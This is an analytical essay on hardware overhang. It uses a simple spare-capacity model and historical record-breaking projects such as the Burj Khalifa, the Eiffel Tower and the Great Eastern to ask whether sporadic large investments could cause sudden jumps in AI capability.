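# Hardware overhang: whether sporadic investment in very large projects could produce sudden jumps in AI capability

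## The argument, and when a gap between projects produces a jump

Hardware overhang is computing capacity that already exists, or that somebody could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI. The term comes from AI forecasters, who are interested in this capacity because it could go into use all at once. A developer makes an AI model through a training run, a long computation that fits the model to data. The number of arithmetic operations in the run is its training compute, and runs with more of it have generally produced better models. If a company or government suddenly carried out a far larger run than anyone had tried, the resulting model might be much more capable than people would have expected from earlier models.

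The reasoning behind that worry applies to any kind of large project, such as a tower, a ship or a data center. Better technology and greater wealth keep raising the limit on how large a project anyone could build. Few builders go anywhere near that limit, because very large projects are expensive and most customers are content with something smaller, so the record can stand for years while the limit rises. When somebody finally builds near the limit, the new project exceeds the old record by all the growth in the limit since that record was set, plus whatever margin the earlier builder left unused. This looks like a sudden jump to anyone who watched only the records. In AI, the limit is the computation that the richest buyer could pay for and get running, and the record is the largest training run so far.

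The argument rests on two claims, that irregular or suddenly larger investment can produce a jump in hardware and that a jump in hardware produces a jump in what AI can do. These are easy to confuse, but the evidence for them is quite different.

Full written statements of the argument are hard to find. The obvious place to look is *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a page where AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, lists reasons to expect a sudden jump around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. One entry covers the idea that intelligence is at bottom a single simple algorithm. Some people argue that if researchers already have that algorithm and only need enough hardware to run it, this would also lead to a jump. The page refers readers to "a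 forthcoming section" on hardware. AI Impacts last updated the page in May 2020, and it still lacks that section.

A neighboring entry on the same page comes closer to this argument. It considers the argument that because human brains are larger than those of our nearest relatives, and humans are vastly more successful, adding hardware to an AI system might also bring disproportionate gains. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware is a cheap way to improve performance, developers should notice this and be using enormous amounts of it long before AGI. A jump would require the opportunity to improve performance this way to appear suddenly.

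This objection is strong where builders know what a larger project would bring and can pay for it, but much weaker where they don't know or where few people want the larger thing. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) raises the possibility that the record for the greatest height reached by a man-made object followed changing demand more than technical progress. If so, people left capacity unused for decades because they had no use for it.

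### Three meanings of "hardware overhang"

In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman complained that neither "compute overhang" nor "hardware overhang" has an agreed definition. He had seen researchers use several, and the friends he asked gave him different answers, most often that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thinks this definition is useless because a developer with good enough algorithms could train such a system on very little hardware, so a claim about hardware means nothing until one says which algorithms are available. He would rather people dropped the term or defined it every time. Commenters on the post listed other uses, including the chance that a small group far from the leading companies makes a breakthrough, and the room that a first AGI would have to improve its own software.

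Three of the meanings in circulation bear on sudden jumps.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes one form of overhang, in which the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, there are probably a great many. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. One reason to expect plenty of hardware is that training a model takes far more computation than running the finished model (inference). A reader's comment under another AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, needed about 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) to train and about eight to run. On those figures, the training hardware alone could run more than a thousand copies.

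AI Impacts doubts that copying an AI onto many computers would cause a jump by itself. Nearly all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, but when a new audio player spreads to millions of machines, it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would amplify a jump that had some other cause. This argument seems right if models improve steadily in small steps. AI Impacts grants that it would fail if the first copy were much better than whatever the computers were doing before.

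Another meaning concerns training runs that somebody could quickly enlarge. Stein-Perlman would choose this definition if the field had to settle on one, and AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes to measure it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. It depends on how many chips the largest run used and how many a developer could use if it wanted to, not on how many exist in the world. Of the three meanings, this one is closest to the general argument about towers and ships. Its natural measure is spare capacity, the ratio of the largest project that could exist at a given time to the largest that does.

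The remaining meaning concerns hardware progress that builds up during a pause. Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a hypothetical policy that bans all progress in AI capabilities everywhere for five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban. Once it ends, developers can train with much more compute than before, and capabilities grow extremely fast, or jump, until they return to their old trend. Heninger attributes this worry to other people and does not share it, at least on the historical evidence.

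The three cases have different triggers: new software, a decision to spend more, and the lifting of a government restriction. A person can believe in one and reject the others. For instance, a ban on large training runs could create spare training capacity where there was none before, but that would not be evidence about whether new software could exploit idle computers.

### Measuring a jump in years

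AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long project on the history of technology, measured how sudden a jump was by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. For each new record in a series, a researcher decides what the trend had been up to then, calculates how many years of progress at that trend the improvement represents, and subtracts the years that actually passed.

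Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit improvement equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts ignores jumps equivalent to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls jumps of ten to a hundred years moderate discontinuities, and jumps of a hundred years or more large ones. A researcher also judges whether a jump is robust, meaning that it stands clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. This matters because, when the record is sparse or erratic, a new point can fall far from the best-guess line without being very surprising.

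AI Impacts points out that, because the measure subtracts the elapsed years, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the progress expected of that century at once has a discontinuity of zero. Fields with rare, very large projects behave this way. A new machine could be twenty times the size of the old one and transform an industry, yet its discontinuity would be zero if extending the old trend to the present would have predicted it.

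The measure is sensible for a forecaster, since the old trend line predicted the right level, but it may be less useful to a government that has to react. AI Impacts compares getting two years' worth of progress over two years with getting none for two years and then all of it at once. It thinks the smoother path would give governments, standard-setters and auditors a better chance to prepare. The size of the step therefore deserves attention even where the discontinuity is zero.

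### A model of spare capacity

A little algebra shows when irregular projects produce a discontinuity and when they produce only a large step. Let the largest feasible project grow at a steady rate g, so that a maximum of M at the start becomes M·e^(gt) after t years. A first builder uses a share s₁ of the maximum at time zero. Nobody builds anything comparable for T years. Then a second builder uses a share s₂ of the maximum as it stands by that time. The sizes are:

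first project = s₁ · M

second project = s₂ · M · e^(gT)

The step between the two projects is the natural logarithm of the second project's size divided by the first's, which equals gT + ln(s₂/s₁). Here gT is the growth in the largest possible size during the gap, and ln(s₂/s₁) is the change in how close the builders came to that limit.

Now let r be the rate at which the record had been growing before the gap. An ordinary year adds r to the logarithm of the record, so dividing the step by r converts it into years of past progress. Subtracting the T years that went by leaves the discontinuity, D:

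D = (gT + ln(s₂/s₁)) / r − T

If the old record had kept pace with the feasible maximum, r equals g, the two terms in T cancel, and what remains is

D = ln(s₂/s₁) / g

The length of the gap between projects does not affect the size of the jump. A longer wait makes the step from one project to the next bigger, but the trend rises by the same extra amount in that time. Only a change in the share of its limit at which a field builds can produce a jump. So the intuitive argument, that a field jumps because it builds rarely, is wrong as it stands. If a field always builds at the same share of its limit, every project will fall on the trend line, however irregular the timing.

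The gap comes back in if the past trend looks flatter than the feasible maximum. With r below g, the formula becomes

D = (g/r − 1) · T + ln(s₂/s₁) / r

and every further year of waiting adds to the discontinuity, even if the share stays the same. It is worth asking how r could have fallen below g in the first place. If an even earlier project used a share s₀, and T₀ years separated it from the first project, then the growth rate of the record between them was r = g + ln(s₁/s₀)/T₀. This is less than g only if s₁ is smaller than s₀, which is to say that builders had been drifting away from the limit. Spare capacity had been piling up before the gap began. A tower like the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which broke a height record after decades in which little happened, is the sort of case where one would look for this.

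The discontinuity also has a maximum size, because no project can use more than all of what is feasible. This means s₂ cannot exceed 1, so when r equals g, the discontinuity is at most ln(1/s₁)/g. Here 1/s₁ is the spare capacity when the earlier builder finished. An estimate of how large a jump a field could produce should therefore start with how much capacity the previous record-holder left unused.

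Suppose, for example, that price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, grows by 35 percent a year, and that the largest sum anyone could spend stays fixed, so that constant spending is a constant share of that sum. The growth rate is realistic, since according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the price-performance of GPUs has doubled roughly every two to two and a half years, or 32 to 41 percent growth a year.

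If the project size that a fixed budget buys grows by 35 percent a year, a project built ten years after the last one at the same cost is about 20 times as large (1.35^10 ≈ 20.1). If the record has also been growing by 35 percent a year, the new project only matches the trend, and there is no discontinuity. If the new project instead costs ten times as much as the last one, it is about 200 times as large, and the extra factor of ten puts it about 7.7 years ahead of the trend (ln 10 / ln 1.35).

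That falls short of the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to count a jump. To reach ten years, the builder would have to spend 20 times as much as before, and to reach a hundred, some ten trillion times as much, which is unrealistic. In a field whose records grow by only 2 percent a year, a tenfold increase in effort equals 116 years of progress. Measuring jumps in years makes them look larger in slow-moving fields, which is a reason for some caution in applying century-long jumps in old technologies to AI.

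The table gives a few more combinations. In all of them price-performance grows by 35 percent a year.

| Earlier growth of the record | Gap | Spending compared with last project | Size compared with last project | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% a year | 10 years | same | 20 times | none |
| 35% a year | 10 years | 10 times | 201 times | 7.7 years |
| 35% a year | 2 years | 10 times | 18 times | 7.7 years |
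| 20% a year | 10 years | same | 20 times | 6.5 years |
| 20% a year | 10 years | 10 times | 201 times | 19.1 years |
| 300% a year | 2 years | 10 times | 18 times | 0.1 years |
| 300% a year | 10 years | same | 20 times | 7.8 years behind trend |

The last two rows use a steeper trend because AI training compute has grown faster than price-performance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts the doubling time of training compute for leading models at about six months, or a fourfold increase each year, and attributes the difference to developers spending more and more money on more chips. In the model's terms, their share had been rising, so r was well above g. On that trend, a project that spends ten times as much after a two-year gap barely keeps up, and one that repeats the old budget after ten years is almost eight years behind.

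So the same purchase can count as a jump of 7.7 years or as no jump, depending on which trend one extends. Spending cannot rise several-fold every year forever, and someone who expects it to level off soon might use price-performance as the baseline. Any later surge in spending would then look like a discontinuity. Someone who expects recent spending growth to continue would see the same surge as part of the trend. The model cannot settle which baseline is right, but anyone using it has to state which one they mean.

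A discontinuity is hardest to establish in the fields where the argument sounds most plausible, those that rarely build large projects. Estimating r requires at least two earlier records, and such a field may have no more than that. Suppose three projects are built in years 0, 3 and 15, all at the same share of a limit that grows by 35 percent a year. If the first has a size of 1, the others have sizes of about 2.5 and 90. Read as exponential growth, the third project is exactly on trend. But two points do not determine the shape of a curve, and a researcher who drew a straight line through the first two would conclude that the third had arrived 168 years early. AI Impacts leans toward exponential curves in ambiguous cases, which would avoid this mistake, and the robustness requirement is meant to catch similar ones.

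What is feasible also depends on how quickly hardware can be supplied, since ten times the money does not immediately buy ten times the hardware. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adjustment costs rise more than quadratically with the rate of investment in computing hardware, because the supply chain relies on specialized equipment that manufacturers cannot expand quickly. If these were the only costs, ten times the money would buy at most about three times the hardware, and the 7.7 years in the example would shrink to less than four. Buyers have other costs too, so the actual reduction is smaller. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that even companies with budgets of many billions wait months or years for large orders of chips, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that the wait gets longer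 as projects grow. A rich buyer could therefore have much more hardware in three years than it could have next month, and only the amount it could have next month is spare capacity that could produce a surprise.

### From more hardware to more capability

Even if the hardware jumps, it takes a further argument to show that AI becomes more capable by a similar amount, or all at once.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities should rise fairly smoothly as compute, research effort and data increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It explicitly does not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time. If capability is a smooth function of compute, and compute suddenly increases 200-fold, capability will jump too. This kind of continuity therefore supports the argument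 for an overhang, although people sometimes cite the smoothness of AI progress against it.

Scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute, size and data, can forecast how far a larger project would reduce that error, but the error is not what most people care about. For scores on broad collections of tests, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Owen (2024), who found them predictable to within 20 percentage points over a tenfold increase in compute. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models with a twentieth of the compute. These results are respectable evidence that the average changes steadily, but 20 points is a sizeable margin, and the results cover only steps of ten or twenty times. A project 200 times the size of the last would go well beyond the range in which anyone had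 checked these forecasts.

Performance on single tasks is less predictable. The DeepMind researchers searched for cases in which a model went from guessing at random to more than 90 percent correct in one step, and found very few. The two they describe are GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which its designers had chosen because larger models tended to do worse on it. Both gains came with an increase in training compute of roughly tenfold or more. The researchers find this reassuring, since new models seldom use that much more compute than existing ones. But a sudden, very large project would be the rare case in which a model does use ten or a hundred times as much, and there would be no models of intermediate size to give warning. The researchers also observe that a smooth curve looks broken when only five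 points cover many orders of magnitude, so some of the surprise would come from the lack of measurements in between, though people would still have to deal with the model's new abilities.

The effect of a jump in compute also depends on thresholds and ceilings. As *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains, a small language model struggles to write coherent sentences, but with more compute its text eventually becomes good enough for a chatbot. The text improves rapidly but continuously, while its usefulness changes much more abruptly. At the other end, more compute may add little or nothing to how well a model does a real task. The same hundredfold increase could therefore create a new industry or slightly improve an existing product, depending on where the last project stopped. It is hard to see how anyone could predict which without a smaller run.

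All this concerns compute that goes into training a single model. Compute also goes into research, where its effect is different in kind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models capability F with the equation

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here K is the total installed compute, x is the share of it that goes to research on capabilities, and φ(F) accounts for the help that better models give to that research. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. With that value, a twentyfold step in hardware makes progress about four and a half times as fast, and a 200-fold step about 14 times as fast. In both cases, capability starts to grow faster when the machines switch on, but it does not jump that day. Gan assumed the value of one half and did not estimate it, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The distinction between faster growth and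 a jump does not depend on them, though fast enough growth would be difficult to tell from a jump.

Hardware is also only one of several inputs. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a developer who suddenly got all the missing chips at the end of a pause would not immediately have the algorithms and supporting infrastructure that progress also needs. AI Impacts describes two extremes for a sudden rise in funding. In one, developers can turn money efficiently into training compute, and capability depends on training compute alone. In the other, spending on a run much larger than any previous one brings almost no benefit. The truth lies somewhere between them, and AI Impacts does not claim to know where. One reason to doubt the first extreme is that developers learn from each run how to do the next. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same laboratory had completed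 one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and a laboratory that skipped the intermediate sizes would lack that experience.

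## The Burj Khalifa and other record heights

Tower builders sometimes skip intermediate sizes. Taipei 101 in Taiwan became the world's tallest building in 2004, at 509.2 meters, and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai raised the record to 828 meters in 2010. Nobody had finished a building of 600 or 700 meters in between. The record's recent history gave no sign of such a jump. Baker and Pawlikowski calculate in *Higher and Higher* that the tallest building of 2004 was only 22 percent taller than that of 1972. The Burj Khalifa was over 60 percent taller than Taipei 101, while no other record-holder of the past century had beaten its predecessor by more than 19 percent, according to The B1M's *Will There Be Another World's Tallest Building?*

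Emaar Properties, a Dubai developer, funded the Burj Khalifa while planning a new district with hotels, apartments and the largest shopping mall in the world. *How Dubai's Burj Khalifa hit the heights* (The National, 2022) reports that Emaar's executives also wanted a building that would send the world a message about Dubai. *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height*, a review of the record-holding skyscrapers since 1890, quotes an Emaar executive who admired how Kuala Lumpur had built a new city center around the Petronas Towers, the record-holders before Taipei 101. A developer that owns the surrounding land can profit from a landmark even if the tower itself barely pays, because people will pay more for homes with a view of it, about 14 percent more in Dubai. The tower cost around $1.5 billion, and its observation deck alone brings in $150 million to $200 million a year.

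The first design for Emaar's Burj Khalifa was only about ten meters taller than Taipei 101, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Bill Baker on the World's Tallest Building*, which reports a talk by William Baker, the tower's lead structural engineer. The design then grew by 310 meters to reach 828 meters, with much of the increase coming after workers had laid the foundations.

Accounts of why it grew differ but are compatible, and all of them concern what the client wanted. Baker said in his talk that the property market was rising and the developers asked for something bigger. The National reports that some of the design team wanted to stay below 550 meters until they heard that the architect I. M. Pei was proposing a much taller building. The B1M says Dubai's officials did not want to pay for a record and lose it a few years later.

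The engineers' contribution to the Burj Khalifa's record height was partly accidental. Baker recalls in New Atlas' *Bill Baker interview* that the first model did so badly in the wind tunnel that his team reshaped the building, and they then found that the new shape could go far higher. He thinks they might have kept the first version if it had worked.

### Whether engineers could have built it earlier

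Wind is the main difficulty in a building this tall. The Burj Khalifa resists it with what Baker calls a buttressed core. A six-sided concrete core around the elevators keeps the tower from twisting, but it is too slender to stand alone at such a height, so three wings spread out from it in a Y shape, each propped by the other two. Baker compares this to someone moving their feet apart when pushed from the side.

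The Y shape also solves a commercial problem. Older towers got their strength from a wide base, which leaves a lot of floor space far from any window. Chicago's Willis Tower set the height record in 1974. Baker told Construction Briefing's *High-rise construction* (2010) that a version taller than 600 meters would have had almost 1.1 million square meters of floor space, which he considers unmarketable. He put the limit of the older structural systems at about 600 meters.

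The idea came from Tower Palace III, an apartment tower in Seoul that Baker's firm had designed with 93 stories. It performed so well in wind tests that the engineers concluded the structure could be built much taller, but zoning problems forced them to cut it to 73. They had just finished that design when the inquiry from Dubai arrived in early 2003.

Baker and Pawlikowski stress that the buttressed core uses conventional materials and construction methods, and that no advance in either led to it. Even so, the right idea alone probably would not have been enough to build an 800-meter tower long before. Popular Science's *The tallest building in the world remains unchallenged* cites the architect Stefan Al, who says that the concrete in the Burj Khalifa could bear about four times the pressure that 1950s concrete could. The contractors also had to pump it some 600 meters up, a record at the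 time. To find a suitable mix, they tested it in pipes laid back and forth across the desert floor, with enough bends to cause the same loss of pressure. A builder in 1960 would have had neither the concrete nor the pumps. By the mid-1990s, when the Petronas Towers were going up with high-strength concrete, a builder would have lacked much less, perhaps little beyond the design and a client who wanted it.

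How much spare capacity there was in 2004 depends on whether one counts the buttressed core. Under the older systems' limit of 600 meters, Taipei 101 had used 85 percent of the possible height, and the next builder could have gone only 18 percent higher. But Baker thinks the buttressed core works up to about 1.2 kilometers. Taipei 101 used 42 percent of that height, and the Burj Khalifa used 69 percent. One can say either that a new idea doubled the limit or that the capacity was already there and nobody had known how to use it. Stein-Perlman's point about hardware and algorithms also applies to towers and their designs.

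### The same tower on different measures

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* compares the Burj Khalifa with several series of height records, and the size of the jump varies widely between them. The tower was about 90 years ahead of the previous trend for buildings. For freestanding structures, which also include observation towers and monuments, it was 32 years ahead of the trend for all those ever built and 35 years ahead of the trend for those still standing. It does not appear among the discontinuities in the series for all structures on land.

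That last series includes guyed masts, which are thin steel towers held upright by cables. The KVLY-TV mast in North Dakota reached 628.8 meters in 1963, making it more than a hundred meters taller than Taipei 101, which opened four decades later. Guyed masts held the record for all structures from 1954 to 2008.

Including masts makes the jump smaller and the earlier trend steeper. The Burj Khalifa is 63 percent taller than Taipei 101 but at most 32 percent taller than the tallest mast. Between the Empire State Building in 1931 and the KVLY mast in 1963, the record for all structures rose by about 7.7 meters a year. Extending that trend to 2009 gives about 985 meters, which is taller than the Burj Khalifa. The 90-year figure for buildings implies an earlier trend of only about 3.3 meters a year. At that rate, the 319 meters that the Burj Khalifa added to Taipei 101's record equal about 96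 years of progress, of which six years had already passed.

A broad record is the highest of several narrow ones, so a jump in one kind of structure affects the broad record only if the new structure also beats the best of every other kind. The Singer Building in New York, at 187 meters in 1908, was 383 years ahead of the trend for buildings, but it did not set the record for all structures because the Eiffel Tower had stood at 300 meters since 1889.

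| Structure | Year | Height in meters | All structures | Freestanding, still standing | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | 62.5 | about 9,000 years | about 9,000 years | not counted |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | 300 | about 10,000 years | 54 years | not counted |
| Singer Building | 1908 | 187 | none | none | 383 years |
| Empire State Building | 1931 | 381 | 19 years | 19 years | 10 years |
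| KVLY-TV mast | 1963 | 628.8 | 20 years | not counted | not counted |
| Taipei 101 | 2004 | 509.2 | none | none | 13 years |
| Burj Khalifa | 2009–10 | 828 (829.8 to the tip) | none | 35 years | 90 years |

The table gives AI Impacts' figures, and "none" means no jump of ten years or more.

A narrower measure can give a smaller jump. The Empire State Building represented 19 years of progress among all structures but only ten among buildings, because the height record for buildings had been rising faster. The building record rose from 94 meters in 1890 to 319 in 1930, while the record for all structures rose only from 300 meters to 319.

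The 90-year estimate also depends on treating earlier growth as linear. *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* finds that record-holding skyscrapers have grown by an average of 1.24 percent a year since 1890, and at that rate the Burj Khalifa was only about 33 years early. Using the slow growth between the Empire State Building and Taipei 101 as the trend, about 0.4 percent a year, gives roughly 116 years. Building heights clearly jumped, but any single estimate of the jump's size is open to some doubt.

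The right measure of height depends on what the height is for. In 1963, a television station could have had an antenna 600 meters up, but nobody could have lived or worked at that height. Even the Burj Khalifa has no occupied floor that high. According to the Council on Vertical Urbanism's *Burj Khalifa* entry, its highest occupied floor is at 585.4 meters, which leaves the top 243 meters unoccupied. The B1M notes that Shanghai Tower is nearly 200 meters shorter, but its highest usable floor is just two meters below the Burj Khalifa's.

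The same choice arises with computing. A training run could be far larger than any earlier one and still be small next to all the computing people already do for other purposes. Whether it counts as a jump depends on whether that other computing could have done the same job, just as whether to compare a building's height with a mast's depends on whether people could live in the mast.

### Pyramids, iron and offices

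The largest jumps in the record followed the flattest trends. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, at 62.5 meters, was about 9,000 years ahead of its trend, because record heights had risen so slowly before it. Some forty years later, the Meidum pyramid reached 91.65 meters, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of another thousand years. AI Impacts acknowledges that the list of earlier structures is surely incomplete, but doubts that the missing ones would make much difference to jumps this size.

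All three explanations seem to apply to Djoser's pyramid. Stone was an old material, but Egyptians had not used it for large buildings before. The purpose, a monumental tomb for a king, was fairly new at that scale. The kingdom could evidently feed and direct more workers than anyone had yet assigned to a single building, which is a kind of spare capacity, though nobody can say how much there was.

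Nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built higher than the great pyramids at Giza. Lincoln Cathedral in England took the record in 1311, beating the Great Pyramid by about a tenth, and AI Impacts does not count it as a discontinuity in any series. If long waits produced jumps, this one should have produced the biggest. Perhaps the practical height limit for stone had hardly risen, or the cathedral's builders had no reason to go higher. Either explanation would fit the algebra of the previous section, in which a long gap does not produce a jump by itself.

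The Eiffel Tower was much taller than it needed to be to break the height record. At 300 meters, it was 77 percent taller than the Washington Monument, which had held the record for five years. AI Impacts estimates that this jump represented about 10,000 years of progress in the series of all structures ever built, but 54 years in the series of freestanding structures still standing.

The two figures differ because several of the tallest medieval church spires had been lost, so by the nineteenth century the tallest standing structure was shorter than the old record. Builders then recovered the lost height, with St Nikolai in Hamburg reaching 147.3 meters in 1874, Rouen Cathedral 151 meters in 1876 and the Washington Monument 169.3 meters in 1884. In the series of standing structures, this recovery looks like a fast trend, and the 54-year figure implies growth of about 2.2 meters a year. The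 series of everything ever built leaves out the recovery, and the 10,000-year figure implies only about 1.3 centimeters a year. Since the tower is the same in both series, the 10,000-year figure reflects several thousand years of near-stagnation more than the work of the tower's engineers.

The Eiffel Tower is also the best example of spare capacity among the older cases. No earlier record holder had been built of wrought iron, but engineers had used it in railway bridges for decades. They had no reason to build such a tall iron tower until the 1889 world's fair in Paris.

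The Empire State Building used a steel frame and electric elevators, both available since the early 1890s, and its owners meant to rent out offices, as the owners of earlier skyscrapers had. But the market had changed. Office rents rose through the 1920s, and developers competed for the record. *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* estimates that New York's record-holders of 1890 to 1931 were expected to return 8 percent on average, when investors considered 5 percent reasonable. These builders were already going about as high as rents would justify, which left little room for a surprise, so the jump in height was small.

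The Empire State Building then held the record for 40 years, although the median record-holder keeps it for only six, according to VoxEU, an economics site. By the end of that time, engineers had learned to save a great deal of steel by moving the supporting columns to the outside of the building to form a stiff tube. The frame of the Willis Tower weighed 33 pounds per square foot of floor, compared with 42 for the Empire State Building. Yet when the World Trade Center took the record in the early 1970s, it was only about 9 percent taller, and AI Impacts lists no discontinuity for it. The long wait and the new structural system did not produce a jump in height because the owners did not ask for one.

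### What followed

No one has built anything taller than the Burj Khalifa in nearly seventeen years, though many have proposed to. The B1M lists Sky City in China (838 meters), a tower in Suzhou (also 838 meters), one in Shenzhen (830 meters) and an observation tower in Dubai (1,300 meters), all of which stalled. Adrian Smith, the architect of the Burj Khalifa, told Popular Science that clients have hired him to design a world's tallest building, enjoyed the publicity and then not built it, and that nine times out of ten the reason was money.

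In 2012 the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat, which keeps the official rankings, forecast that at least eight buildings of 600 meters or more would exist by 2020. Construction Specifier's *The tallest buildings in 2020* reports that there were three. The council had also predicted that the height record would more than double between 2000 and 2020, but the Burj Khalifa still held the record in 2020, at 1.8 times the height of the Petronas Towers, the record holder in 2000. The forecasters had mistaken one very large increase and a list of even larger projects for a new trend.

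They were relying mainly on the Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, another Y-shaped design by Smith, with a planned height of 1,000 meters. Elevator World's *The 20 Tallest in 2020*, a version of the council's forecast, put the start of work in January 2012. Work began in April 2013 and was scheduled to take just over five years, but it stopped in 2018 with the tower at about a quarter of its planned height. A contractor's troubles, rising costs and the arrest of prominent backers in an anti-corruption purge all seem to have contributed.

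Construction of the Jeddah Tower resumed in 2025. By late October 2026 the tower had reached 484 meters and 121 floors, and the contractor was adding about four floors a month, according to *Future world's tallest building about to hit major construction milestone* (Kim, 2026). The team expected to pass 500 meters around Thanksgiving, but on December 1 TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* still described that mark as upcoming. The work will get harder at about 700 meters, where the structure changes from a core with walls to a single tube and the builders will have to change their methods. High winds have already slowed them for part of this year. The contractor's project director expects the tower to pass the Burj Khalifa around the third quarter of 2028, according to *Future world's tallest tower faces El Niño challenge* (Kim, 2026).

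If the Jeddah Tower reaches 1,000 meters that year, the record will have grown by 21 percent in 18 years. Growth at the long-run rate of 1.24 percent a year would give about 25 percent, so the tower would be slightly late. Compared with a linear trend of 3.3 meters a year, it would be about 34 years early. Either way, it will surprise few people who follow construction, because architects were competing to design it in 2009 and it has been on public lists of future record-holders since at least 2012.

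Very tall buildings generally give this kind of notice. The World Economic Forum's *Bigger and bolder* calls the pipeline of future skyscrapers very predictable because each one takes so long, citing the Ping An Finance Center in Shenzhen, which developers proposed in 2008 and finished in 2017. A public list of projects shows which towers could exist in five or ten years, since a tower missing from the list will almost certainly not be built by then. But the council's failed forecast suggests that the list is a poor guide to how many of those towers will be finished.

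There was less warning of the Burj Khalifa than of the Jeddah Tower, but for more than three years observers could have known that a new record was probably coming. Emaar launched the project in 2003, construction began in January 2004, and the unfinished tower passed Taipei 101 in July 2007. The size of the jump was much harder to predict, because the planned height was still growing after the foundations were in. Someone who had seen only the first design would have expected a building about nine meters taller than Taipei 101.

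## The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun

The Burj Khalifa beat the old height record by a wide margin and gave its developer the landmark it wanted, but the SS Great Eastern, which beat its predecessors by far more, was a commercial disaster. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed this iron steamship for the voyage to Australia, which it never made. When it was launched in London in January 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship. Sixty years later, the German army built the Paris Gun, which sent shells 42 kilometers into the air but was of little military use. Grace counts both among the ten events in AI Impacts' survey that were clearly more than a century ahead of trend.

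### Coal for Australia

Early steamships burned so much coal that few could cross an ocean and still have room for much cargo. Australia was especially hard to reach by steam. *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam* (Hatton, 2025) reports that ships sailing around the Cape of Good Hope had no coaling station in the 6,000 miles beyond it. Coal was also expensive everywhere east of the Cape, because for years sailing ships had to bring it from South Wales. Brunel's earlier ship, the Great Britain, carried about 1,200 tons of coal, enough to steam for 30 days at most, but the voyage to Melbourne took 65 days on average, and the ship covered much of the distance under sail.

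Brunel's solution was a ship large enough to carry coal for the round trip to Australia. Doubling every dimension of a ship gives it eight times the volume but only four times the hull surface to drag through the water, so a larger ship needs a smaller share of its space for fuel. In 1853 he expected the ship to burn about 200 tons of coal a day, five times as much as the Great Britain, though it would be nearly six times as large and about three knots faster. He expected it to reach Australia in 36 days, so the round trip would take about 14,400 tons, and the plans allowed for 15,000. He told the directors of the company that would own the ship that the largest design would also be the most economical for the Australian trade.

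These directors were unusually open to such a proposal because their company had no work. According to History of the Atlantic Cable's *Great Eastern*, they had founded the Eastern Steam Navigation Company in 1851 to serve Australia and had counted on a government mail contract. In March 1852 the government gave the contract to a rival, P&O, although the directors had submitted a lower bid.

The Great Eastern, at 692 feet, was too long to build in wood. The Royal Navy's longest wooden warships, Mersey and Orlando, were 335 feet long, and the strain on their hulls opened the seams. Brunel gave the Great Eastern two skins of iron plate, one inside the other, with ribs running along its length as in the Britannia Bridge, a railway bridge in Wales made of iron tubes. This made the hull stiff enough to bear its own weight when waves lifted only the middle or only the ends. Iron walls divided the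 inside into nineteen compartments. In 1862, a rock off Long Island tore an 83-foot gash in the outer skin, but the inner skin stayed intact and the ship continued to New York.

The double hull was new, but Brunel had already launched a large iron-hulled ship, the Great Britain, in 1843. Shipbuilders had therefore had the means to go well beyond the size limits of wooden ships for about fifteen years.

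### Four hundred years or eleven

*Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest battleships, using data that begin in 1637, because AI Impacts had no long series of record sizes for ships in general. The main measure is an old form of tonnage, which estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. HMS Duke of Wellington, the naval record-holder from 1852, came to 3,759 tons and the Great Eastern to 22,990. If we assume that the naval record had been growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of trend. Measured by displacement, the ship's actual weight, it was 407 years ahead, so the result does not depend on the tonnage formula.

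Warships are a fair but imperfect substitute for all ships. The largest ship of the mid-1850s, the liner RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. Grace reasons that the record for all ships can never have been below the naval record. If the two were nearly equal just before the Great Eastern, the overall record cannot have grown much faster than the naval one over the whole period. It could still have grown faster in the last few decades, which would have mattered most to a forecaster in 1857.

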